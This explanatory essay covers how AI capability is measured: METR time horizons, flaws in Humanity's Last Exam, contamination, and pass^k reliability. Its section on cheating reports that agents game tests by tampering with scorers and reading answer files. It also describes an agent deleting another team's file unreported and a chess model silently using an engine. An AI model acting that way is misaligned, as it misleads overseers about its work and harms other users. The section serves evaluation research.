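# How Competent AI Systems Are Now, and What Trends Say About Their Future Ability

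## Present level and rate of growth as two separate questions

The present level of artificial intelligence (AI) is how well today's systems perform, including how often they fail. Its rate of growth is how fast that performance rises from one generation of systems to the next. People often confuse the two, partly because both appear in the same charts and news stories. Two events of November 2026 show how much they can differ.

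On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found working with Claude, the company's language model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of the prime numbers. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, explains that mathematicians had tried to prove it for more than 160 years. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, rather than as an ordinary paper. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checking programs had accepted it.

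That same month, researchers at Google published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer in a minute or two. The best five models still got 2% to 4% of the questions wrong on a single try, sometimes by miscounting the objects in a picture.

Competence means what people can count on a system to do under stated conditions. The proof leaves that largely open, because a single success doesn't establish a success rate. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine article reporting that Alpöge worked with Claude for months, returning to it repeatedly with an expert's guidance. Failed attempts hardly matter for a proof, because the checker rejects them and only time is lost, but they matter a great deal for a system that counts stock from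 a warehouse camera all day.

The miscounted picture comes from a single date, and measuring a rate of growth takes at least two. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the models that Kelly and colleagues tested, answered 85.7% of the questions correctly on a single try. The later Fable 5.2 answered 93.4% correctly, so the share of failures fell by more than half, though a small part of the gain came from fewer refusals to answer. With the right picture, someone could have gotten a similar mistake from either version, so one mistake would not have shown the improvement. Two versions are still too few to establish a trend. The 2% to 4% error rate also doesn't apply to everyday questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already gotten wrong.

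### What a statement about level has to specify

A claim that AI can or cannot do a task is incomplete without the system, the tools it had, the number of tries it made, and the people it was compared with. The field has a term for each of these conditions.

The models discussed here are trained programs, mostly large language models, which take in text, and often images, and reply in text. A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given date. When Kelly and colleagues wrote their first questions, in May and June 2026, they tested them on models including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 18 models in their final results, 16 came out after the question-writing had ended. A claim that frontier models fail at a task can therefore be out of date by the time it is published.

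By itself, a model only produces replies. For longer tasks, developers put it inside a harness, software that gives the model tools such as a command line or a web browser. The harness runs each command the model writes, returns the result and prompts the model for its next step, until the model finishes the task or reaches a limit on time or text. A model that pursues a goal in this way over many steps is called an agent.

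The harness affects the score, so the score measures the model and harness together. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, describes its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its staff first try the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a suitable harness (which they call a "scaffold") and make adjustments to remove spurious failures before they run the main test. Kelly and colleagues instead wanted to isolate the model, so they allowed only one question and one reply, with no search, code or other tools. Their results therefore don't show how the same models would do on the same pictures with image-processing software.

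Both groups built a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that is used to compare systems. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, another language model checks whether each answer matches a reference answer. METR's benchmark has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success criteria that a computer can evaluate. Benchmark designers choose tasks partly for convenience. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that most benchmarks use tasks that are self-contained and easy to verify, while much of what people do at work is neither.

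A rollout is one independent attempt by a model at one task. Researchers need several because a model's output usually involves some randomness, so it can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. METR runs each task six times. Kelly and colleagues also used six rollouts per question, for a total of 58,752 attempts across 544 questions and 18 models. About 5% of the 5,823 failures had causes other than a wrong answer: a safety filter blocked the reply, the model reached the limit on output length before it answered or, in five cases, something went wrong in the testing set-up.

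Many models also have an adjustable reasoning effort, a setting for how much reasoning the model writes out before it answers. This setting can matter as much as the choice of model. On *Humanity's First Exam*, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash got 55.0% of single tries right at its minimal setting, 81.3% at low and 83.8% at high. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, scored 96.9% at low effort and 96.8% at the highest, so extra effort did not improve its score. A score reported without its effort setting could come from a quick, cheap configuration or a slow, expensive one.

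Finally, a human baseline measures how people do on the same tasks. Kelly and colleagues had four people attempt the original question in each group of four similar ones, with pen and paper and no calculator. On the questions that made it into the benchmark, a person working alone was right 90.8% of the time, compared with 96% to 98% for the best five models. The comparison is rough, because the people saw only a quarter of the questions, and the selection favoured people, since a question stayed in only if at least three of the four had solved it. Still, it shows that people also get easy questions wrong, which collections of silly AI mistakes tend to obscure, and a fair statement about the level of AI has to allow for this.

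METR's human baseline is a time rather than a score. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and averages the times of successful attempts. This is difficult and costly for the longest tasks. When METR enlarged its benchmark in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the rest were estimates (METR, 2026).

### The arithmetic of doubling

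Rates of AI progress are usually given as a doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. If the doubling time is *d* months, the quantity grows by a factor of 2 to the power *t*/*d* in *t* months. With a doubling time of seven months, there are 12/7, or about 1.7, doublings in a year, so the quantity grows by a factor of about 3.3. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, there are about 3.3 doublings in a year, and the quantity grows about tenfold.

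| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years | Time to grow 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 11 times | 47 months |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times | 27 months |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 102 times | 24 months |

Halving the doubling time squares the yearly growth factor, so modest-looking disagreements about doubling times lead to large disagreements about the future. METR first put the doubling time of its "time horizon" at seven months, for the years 2019 to 2025. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time. By November 2026, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gave four months as the doubling time on METR's chart before its latest update. Over two years, the time horizon would grow about 11 times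 at the slower pace and 64 times at the faster one.

The calculation also runs backwards, from two levels to a rate. Lee lists GPT-4, released in March 2023, at tasks of 4 minutes, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at tasks of 3 hours. That is a 45-fold increase in 29 months. Since 45 is about five and a half doublings, each one took a little over five months. (METR fits a line through many models, which is much safer than relying on two.)

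Suppose the people METR hired were slow, and a typical expert would need only half as long for every task. The two levels drop to 2 minutes and an hour and a half, but their ratio is still 45, so the doubling time is unchanged. Researchers can therefore be badly wrong about the level and still be right about the rate. On a chart with a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount, steady doubling is a straight line, and an error that scales every task time by the same factor shifts the line up or down without changing its slope.

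*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with more attention to the uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The estimated levels of the time horizon were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the ordinary variation between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

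A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months of progress if the doubling time is 3.6 months. A forecaster who wants to know roughly when models will manage month-long projects can tolerate that difference, but it is too large for a manager who has a five-hour job to hand over tonight. The same factor separates a model that completes five-hour jobs half the time from one that reaches that success rate only on jobs of about two hours.

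The two questions are still linked, because every estimate of a rate depends on measurements of level. Errors in those measurements cancel only when they affect all the models alike. If METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, the timings at the top of the scale would be too short relative to those at the bottom, and the slope would be wrong too. ErnestScribbler names this as the one bias that the available data could not rule out. A poor measurement of the newest model also makes the rate unreliable. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR's central estimate was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether progress had sped up in those months or the jump was a statistical artifact.

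### Two mistaken inferences

People often mistakenly infer from an AI system's failure at an easy task that its progress is illusory, which confuses its present level with its rate of growth. The inference needs a further premise, such as that abilities arrive in the order in which people find tasks difficult, so that a system that can't count mugs can't really have done anything harder. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis counts against that premise. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, notes that the Lean code is probably longer than all the Lean ever written by a human, and the checking programs accepted it, a result that doesn't depend on how well Claude counts.

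A more careful version of the argument is that some failures persist from model to model while other scores climb, and that these failures mark a gap current methods will not close. This is worth taking seriously, but it is a claim about the rate of improvement on particular tasks. Testing it requires giving successive models the same questions and seeing whether the failures go away, since a screenshot of one bad answer can't show a rate of improvement.

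Conversely, rapid growth doesn't show that an AI system is already competent, because it can start from a very low level. If a system could handle only ten-second tasks, a tenfold increase in a year would still leave it below two minutes. Even a long time horizon may fall short of what a user needs, because the usual measure is the task length at which a model fails about half the time. The tasks used to measure it may also differ from the user's work. METR says that an eight-hour time horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs, partly because most jobs do not consist of well-specified tasks that a computer can score.

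Figures from inside the AI companies also suggest that a single curve could hardly describe what AI systems can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's own researchers use coding agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that these agents now finish 46% of research tasks in the two-to-four-hour range without help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of a trained model.

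In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI's internal data. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times those in OpenAI's real work. The two figures come from different kinds of task, so the ratio does not show that METR measured its own tasks badly, but it does suggest that the chart could be a very inaccurate guide to ordinary research work. Naam adds that task lengths in OpenAI's real work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. This claim about the growth rate is based on four months of data, and it could turn out to be wrong even if the 33-fold gap in level remained.

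## What a test score shows about competence

The gap Naam found between METR's tasks and OpenAI's real work is one sign that a test score differs from competence. A score records how one system did on one set of tasks under the tester's conditions. It is evidence of what people can count on the system to do, but the strength of that evidence depends on facts not included in the score.

Competence also differs from the best performance anyone can get out of a system. Elicitation is the process of finding that best performance by choosing the harness, the instructions and the reasoning effort. Propensity is what a system tends to do when nobody has told it how to approach a task.

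A chess experiment shows the difference between these notions. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that the test was of its ability to play chess. A chess engine, a program that calculates strong moves, was available on the same machine. The model used the engine in all 20 attempts, won 19 games and drew the other, and never mentioned the engine in its final output. Hoang then added a file that defined "your own ability" as what the model could work out for itself. In five more attempts, it did not use the engine and lost. Anyone who publishes a single chess score for the model has to decide whether to report how well it plays with the engine, how well it plays without it, or that it uses the engine when the instructions leave the choice open.

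Now suppose that a model scores 90% on a test of bookkeeping, and a firm concludes that it can keep the firm's books. The conclusion needs several further premises:

1. The answer key is right, so the model really did 90% of the tasks correctly.
2. The test has enough tasks that another set of the same kind would give much the same score.
3. The model did the tasks itself, without having seen the answers and without cheating.
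4. The firm will run the model as the testers did, with the same tools, effort and instructions.
5. The tasks resemble the firm's books in the respects that make bookkeeping hard.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a good case for testing these premises. Researchers have examined it closely, and the best published score rose from 8% to 74% in under two years.

### How the exam's makers chose its questions

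The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) because older tests had become too easy. Leading models were scoring above 90% on MMLU, a popular test of academic knowledge. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote questions for HLE, with $500,000 in prizes on offer (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). One question is how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Another is for which kinds of graph a certain random process settles into a uniform distribution.

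Several frontier models tried each question before any human reviewer saw it, and the organisers rejected the questions that the models could answer. A multiple-choice question passed this stage if the models did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions that the models failed. Two rounds of expert review then produced the public set of 2,500, and the organisers held back a private set.

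OpenAI's o1 got 8.0% of the public questions right, the best score on the full set at the time. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that such low scores are partly due to the filter, which the organisers used to remove questions that models found manageable. The 8% therefore doesn't show that o1 could answer only one in twelve expert questions in general. Phan and colleagues also warn against reading much into small gains near zero, because models sometimes guess right.

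Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with tools. A rise of 66 points is far too large to come from lucky guessing, and it is good evidence of rapid progress on questions of this kind. Some of the rise may come from the tools, since Phan and colleagues only prompted their models for reasoning and a final answer.

### Wrong answers in the key

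A score measures agreement with the answer key, and the key can be wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, September 2026) closely reviewed 99 of HLE's physics questions, all of which need several steps of reasoning and have an exact answer. In 16 of them, the reference answer was incorrect or made no physical sense.

Let *e* be the share of questions with a wrong key, *c* the model's accuracy on the sound questions, and *m* the rate at which it happens to match a wrong key. Then

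score = (1 − *e*) × *c* + *e* × *m*

A perfect solver has *c* = 1 and *m* = 0, so it would score 83/99, or about 84%, on these questions. Ambiguous questions lower the maximum score further. For example, answering one question about metal fatigue requires assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The answer key uses ten million, but one million is equally standard, and a model that uses it gets no credit.

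A model that scored 80% on the 99 questions would therefore be close to perfect. A score of 95% would be suspicious, because the model would have to match the key on many questions where the key is wrong. It could do that by making the same mistakes as the people who wrote the questions, or by having seen the key.

Physics is only one of HLE's hundred or more subjects, so the cap on the whole exam could be higher or lower. If the error rate were the same in every subject, and Fable 5.2 never gave the same wrong answer as the key, its score of 74.2% would mean it answered about 89% of the sound questions correctly.

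The filter concentrates errors, which could explain why the test had an error rate of 16% even after two rounds of expert review. Models nearly always fail a question with a wrong answer key, because their true answers are marked wrong. Suppose only 3% of the 70,000 attempts involved a wrong key, and all of those questions survived the filter. They would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers, or 16%. Any test built from questions that the best models fail has this problem. Kelly and colleagues had some protection in *Humanity's First Exam*, because they kept only questions that most of their human testers had solved.

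A model can also reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 worked solutions from three frontier models and, using corrected answer keys, found that 154 reached the right answer but 24 of those contained a false step. The count of 24 is uncertain because two separate reviews, one by physicists and one by language models, agreed only 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, and the lead author had to settle 16 of the 24 cases. Still, an engineer who wants to reuse a derivation with different numbers needs the steps to be right, and an exam that marks only final answers doesn't check them.

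### Sampling error and saturation

Even with a perfect answer key, a test is only a sample of the tasks it might have included. If a model succeeds on a share *p* of all such tasks, and a test contains *n* of them, the standard error of its score is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. For a score of 90% on 100 tasks, this is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1/100, or 3 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 84% to 96%. The bookkeeping firm's system could therefore fail on anywhere from one task in twenty-five to about one in six.

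Scores are more precise on tests with more questions. At Fable 5.2's score, the standard error on HLE's 2,500 questions is just under 1 point. On a test of 40 questions, the standard error can reach 8 points.

Running the same questions again helps much less. Yeadon and colleagues had three solutions to each of 79 questions, and solutions to the same question share its difficulty. Treating all 237 as independent would have made the error bars too narrow, so they calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole questions. Sampling error is the easiest of these doubts to quantify, which may be why papers often report it without quantifying the others.

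Benchmarks can also become saturated as models improve, meaning the best systems score too high to be told apart. Errors in the answer key can cause this at scores well below 100%. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, from its main index in September 2026 because models had saturated it. In October, the company also replaced HLE with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond. That score and Fable 5.2's 74.2% on HLE can't be used to rank the two models, because the questions differ.

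Saturation can also hide improvement. When scores level off just below a test's maximum, the plateau is no evidence of whether the models have stopped improving or the test has no questions left that could measure an improvement.

### Contamination

Contamination occurs when test items get into a model's training data, so the model can recall answers instead of working them out. The public HLE questions have been online since early 2025, and newer models may have trained on them. The organisers can check for this using the private set. If a model does much better on the public questions than on private ones of similar difficulty, it has probably memorised some of the answers. A model that repeatedly gives the same strange wrong answers as the answer key has probably seen the key.

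A model with a search tool can find answers during the test as well. Before releasing HLE, Scale AI used models with web search to flag questions that might be easy to look up, then checked these by hand and removed the ones that were. That check covered only what was online then, which didn't include the exam itself. The US standards agency NIST calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task with information it wouldn't have in the setting the test imitates. For example, a programming agent might find the repaired version of the code it has to repair.

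Testers increasingly keep their questions or answers private. As of October 2026, private test sets or held-out answers account for 60% of Artificial Analysis's index. Keeping them private makes memorisation harder, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the answer key. Yeadon and colleagues could find the errors in HLE only because its makers had published the questions and answers.

### Cheating on the test

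An agent can also pass a test without doing the task, for instance by tampering with the scoring program. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. It points out that a model may then seem to have an ability when it has only exploited a flaw in the task.

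Models differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which lists the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

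| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The ranking near the top is uncertain. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, probably in part because 25 scenarios are a small sample, no matter how many times Gray Swan repeats them. But sampling error could not plausibly explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%.

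Finding how much cheating raised a test score requires going through the runs on that test. The cheating rates above can't be subtracted from the score, because some runs with cheating fail anyway and other tests offer different opportunities to cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined runs from 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answer from the testing system's own files. Without those passes, the average fell to 26.1%. Cheating inflated individual models' scores by as much as five times. The 26.1% is best read as a minimum, since a model that looked up a solution might have been able to find it without cheating.

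Cheating can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one model solves 60% of tasks honestly and never cheats, while another solves 40% honestly and passes half of the rest by cheating. The second model scores 70% and ranks higher. When cheating rates differ as much as those in Gray Swan's table, comparing two models' scores on a test with exploitable flaws tells us little until someone has audited the runs.

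Telling models not to cheat helps only partly. When Kouremetis listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the share of runs with cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more. Fixing the test may work better. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that simple changes to the test environment removed 87.7% of the exploits without lowering the task completion rate. It also found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. A low cheating rate on Gray Swan's ordinary tasks may therefore not carry over to the most difficult tests.

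A model's cheating rate also depends on what it has just seen. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with more than 20,000 agents, built on six frontier models, that could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. A cheating rate is itself a test score, so a firm relying on one has to ask the same questions about it as about any other score.

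### The tester's set-up and the user's

A firm that buys a model because of its test score gets the system that was tested only if it copies the test set-up. It may not prepare its harness as carefully as METR does, or may choose a lower reasoning effort to save money. Artificial Analysis prints the effort setting beside each model's name, and the three highest scores in its October index came from the "max" setting. A buyer who ignores the label could be badly misled, as the spread of Gemini 3.6 Flash's scores on *Humanity's First Exam* showed.

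Weak elicitation causes the opposite error. Yeadon and colleagues also tested how well models find mistakes in written reasoning, and ran one of them, Kimi K3, at a low thinking setting because of the cost. They state that its results are not a claim about what it can do. More reports of failure should include this kind of warning, because a failure may show only that the tester's set-up didn't bring out an ability, whereas an honest success shows that the system has it.

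### Whether the test measures the right thing

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Phan and colleagues think a high score on HLE would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself suggest that a model could do research on its own. A researcher has to decide which question to ask and when an answer is good enough, and HLE's contributors made both decisions in advance.

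HLE mixes abilities even within the subjects it covers. The hummingbird question mostly tests whether a model knows a fact, while the one about graphs tests reasoning. When Yeadon and colleagues looked for physics questions that need several steps of physical reasoning, they discarded 45 of their 144 candidates. A model could therefore gain points in physics by learning more facts, without getting better at reasoning. HLE-Diamond has equal numbers of knowledge and reasoning questions, but a single total still doesn't show which kind a model has improved on.

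A score also doesn't show whether a model can tell when it is wrong, which matters greatly at work. Phan and colleagues asked each model to state its confidence along with its answer. A well-calibrated model is right half the time when it claims 50% confidence. For the models of early 2025, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was more than 70 percentage points, because they gave wrong answers with high confidence. Suppose two models both score 90% on bookkeeping entries. If one flags its doubtful entries, a bookkeeper can check those and trust the rest, but the bookkeeper has to check every entry from a model that is equally sure of everything.

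The firm could avoid many of these problems by giving the model a few hundred of last year's entries, which its accountants have already checked. The entries are probably not in any training data, the answers are about as reliable as the firm's own accounts, and the firm can test the model in the set-up it intends to use. Someone would still have to watch for cheating and run the entries more than once to learn whether the model fails on the same ones each time.

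## Reliability as success on every attempt

Suppose the bookkeeping firm runs each of last year's entries through the model six times, and the model gets one entry right on five of the six attempts. How good that is depends on how the firm will use the model. The firm may get only one try at each entry, it may be able to try repeatedly and keep the best result, or it may need every try to succeed. Researchers use a different measure for each situation, and the same model can score very well on one and poorly on another.

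### Pass@k and pass^k

Let *n* be the number of attempts at a task and *c* the number that succeed, and let C(*a*, *b*) be the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Then

pass@1 = *c*/*n*

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

Pass@1 estimates the chance that a single attempt succeeds, pass@k the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k the chance that all *k* succeed. Each is averaged over all the tasks to give a benchmark score. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used pass@k to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where an agent has to handle the same request correctly every time.

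For the bookkeeping entry, pass@1 is 5/6, or 83%. Pass@4 is 100%, because any four of the six attempts include at least one success. There are 15 ways to choose four attempts from six, and 5 of them leave out the failure, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%.

Raising the success rate to the power *k* instead, which here gives 48%, overstates pass^k on average. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) used this method for GPT-5.2, which attempted 507 business tasks 20 times each, and reported a pass^20 of 11.75%. The model completed only 44 of the tasks (8.7%) on all 20 attempts.

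The exact formula is right on average over many tasks but imprecise for any single task. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of 8 successes in 10 attempts, for which the formula gives a pass^8 of 1/45, or 2.2%. A system with a true success rate of 80% would succeed eight times in a row about 17% of the time.

Small changes to a task can also expose failures. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues wrote four versions of each question and multiplied the four pass^4 values. If a model succeeds on all six attempts at three versions and on five of six at the fourth, its average accuracy is 23/24, or 96%. Its chance of succeeding on all of 16 attempts, four at each version, is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1/3, or 33%.

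### How small error rates compound

When attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of *k* successes in a row is *p* to the power *k*.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 in a row | 100 in a row | 1,000 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The same arithmetic applies to the steps of one long task if every step has to be right. An agent that gets 99% of steps right would finish a 100-step task only 37% of the time. This estimate is too low for agents that notice and fix their own mistakes.

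The table also shows why the rate of success on every attempt can appear flat for years and then improve quickly. When single-try accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, the chance of ten successes in a row rises from 0.1% to only 11%, but a much smaller rise in accuracy, from 90% to 99%, increases that chance from 35% to 90%. A low pass^k today is therefore weak evidence that it will stay low.

### Inconsistency and consistent failure

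Two systems can both average 90% and fail in different ways. One might always succeed on nine-tenths of the tasks and always fail on the rest, so its pass^k is 90% however large *k* is. The other might have a 90% chance of success on every task, so its pass^k falls towards zero as *k* grows.

Real systems are somewhere in between. In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer, the agent changes orders or bookings under the company's rules, and a program compares the final database with the correct one. Yao and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, was about 25%. Pass^8 would have been 2% if every task had carried the same 61% chance of success, and 61% if the model had failed on the same tasks every time.

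*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar mixture for one of Anthropic's Sonnet models, which attempted 87 tasks five times each. The model passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time. A benchmark that kept only one run per task could have counted any of the 24 as a success. For the 18 models on *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues report that, of the questions a model did not get right on all six attempts, roughly half were ones it failed every time and half were ones it sometimes got right.

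Inconsistency is easier to fix than consistent failure, because the system succeeds some of the time. If a model is right on five attempts in six, the majority answer of three independent attempts is right 93% of the time. But if it is right on only one attempt in six and keeps giving the same wrong answer, a majority vote lowers its accuracy to 7%. A consistent failure calls for a different tool, more training or a person to take over. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, includes one category of task on which 11 of 13 agents never got all three attempts right, and the agents repeated the same failures when they tried again.

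Repeated attempts help most when there is a way to pick out a correct one, as Lean can by checking formal proofs. A version of Codex solved 37.7% of programming problems with one attempt at each. With 100 attempts per problem and tests to identify a working program, it solved 77.5%. When Chen and colleagues instead chose the program to which the model assigned the highest average probability, it solved only 44.5%.

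The best model can therefore depend on whether the user can check its work. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of software engineering in unfamiliar code, Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 tasks at least once in five runs, while GPT-6 Astra solved 36. But GPT-6 Astra solved 15 tasks on all five runs, and Opus 5.5 solved only 9.

In some work, an agent can't simply retry after a mistake, because it can't unsend an email or take back a payment. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) gave 19 models five attempts at each of 467 tasks involving chains of calls to online services. The models scored similarly on the share of tasks they solved at least once, which ranged from 85% to 92%, but differed much more on the share they solved all five times, which ranged from 42% to 86%.

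### The Princeton reliability study

Pass^k counts only successes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton, 2026) takes a broader view of reliability, drawn from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people. It divides reliability into four dimensions, with twelve metrics that all run from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
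|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether runs of the same task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Action types | How similar the mix of actions is between runs |
| Consistency | Action order | How similar the sequence of actions is between runs |
| Consistency | Resources | How little the cost, time and number of calls vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal accuracy |
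| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy after changes to data formats and tool interfaces, relative to normal |
| Robustness | Wording | Accuracy with paraphrased instructions, relative to normal |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | How often a success has higher stated confidence than a failure |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome |
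| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur |

If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its runs at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². This is 1 when every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 when half succeed. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Safety is reported separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

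The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The other benchmark consisted of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, which originally had 50 before other researchers found errors in 24 of them. The team ran each task five times, with the models' randomness setting at zero where they could control it. Results still varied, because details such as server load can slightly change a model's calculations. The team also paraphrased the instructions, including with typos, injected faults into a fifth of the tool calls, and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was.

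Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Calibration and safety improved noticeably, but outcome consistency remained low, and discrimination got worse for some recent models on GAIA. Most agents handled broken tools well, yet several did much worse when someone reworded the instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

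*New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about an earlier version of the study, calls this difference the "capability-reliability gap". That version covered 14 models and put outcome consistency between 30% and 75%, but its formula wrongly gave zero to every task with mixed results. With the corrected formula, the range on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* is 55% to 87%. The team also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file on their own machine and from public websites, so it blocked that access. The main finding held after both corrections.

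### Testing the finding

The researchers designed their metrics not to rise automatically with accuracy, so some lag is unsurprising. An agent that fails every time scores high on outcome consistency. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds on 16.7% of attempts, but its outcome consistency of 0.80 is higher than that of ten more accurate agents. As such an agent improves, it can start to succeed on some runs of tasks it used to fail every time, which lowers its consistency score even though no user would prefer the old version.

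Very high accuracy does guarantee high consistency. At an average accuracy of *a*, outcome consistency can't be lower than (2*a* − 1)². That minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.36 at 80%, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be reliable, but reply that current agents are far from perfect and that researchers will keep writing harder benchmarks. This reply is good for benchmarks but weaker for the bookkeeping firm, because its entries don't get harder as models improve.

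The size of the gap also depends on the scale. On the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability looks almost flat by comparison, partly because robustness, a third of the score, was already 0.84 or higher for every agent and had little room to rise. But between the least and the most reliable agent, the share of failed attempts falls by 70% and the distance from perfect reliability falls by 58%. Reliability does seem to lag, but it mostly rises with accuracy, and the correlation between the two across the 15 agents is about 0.92.

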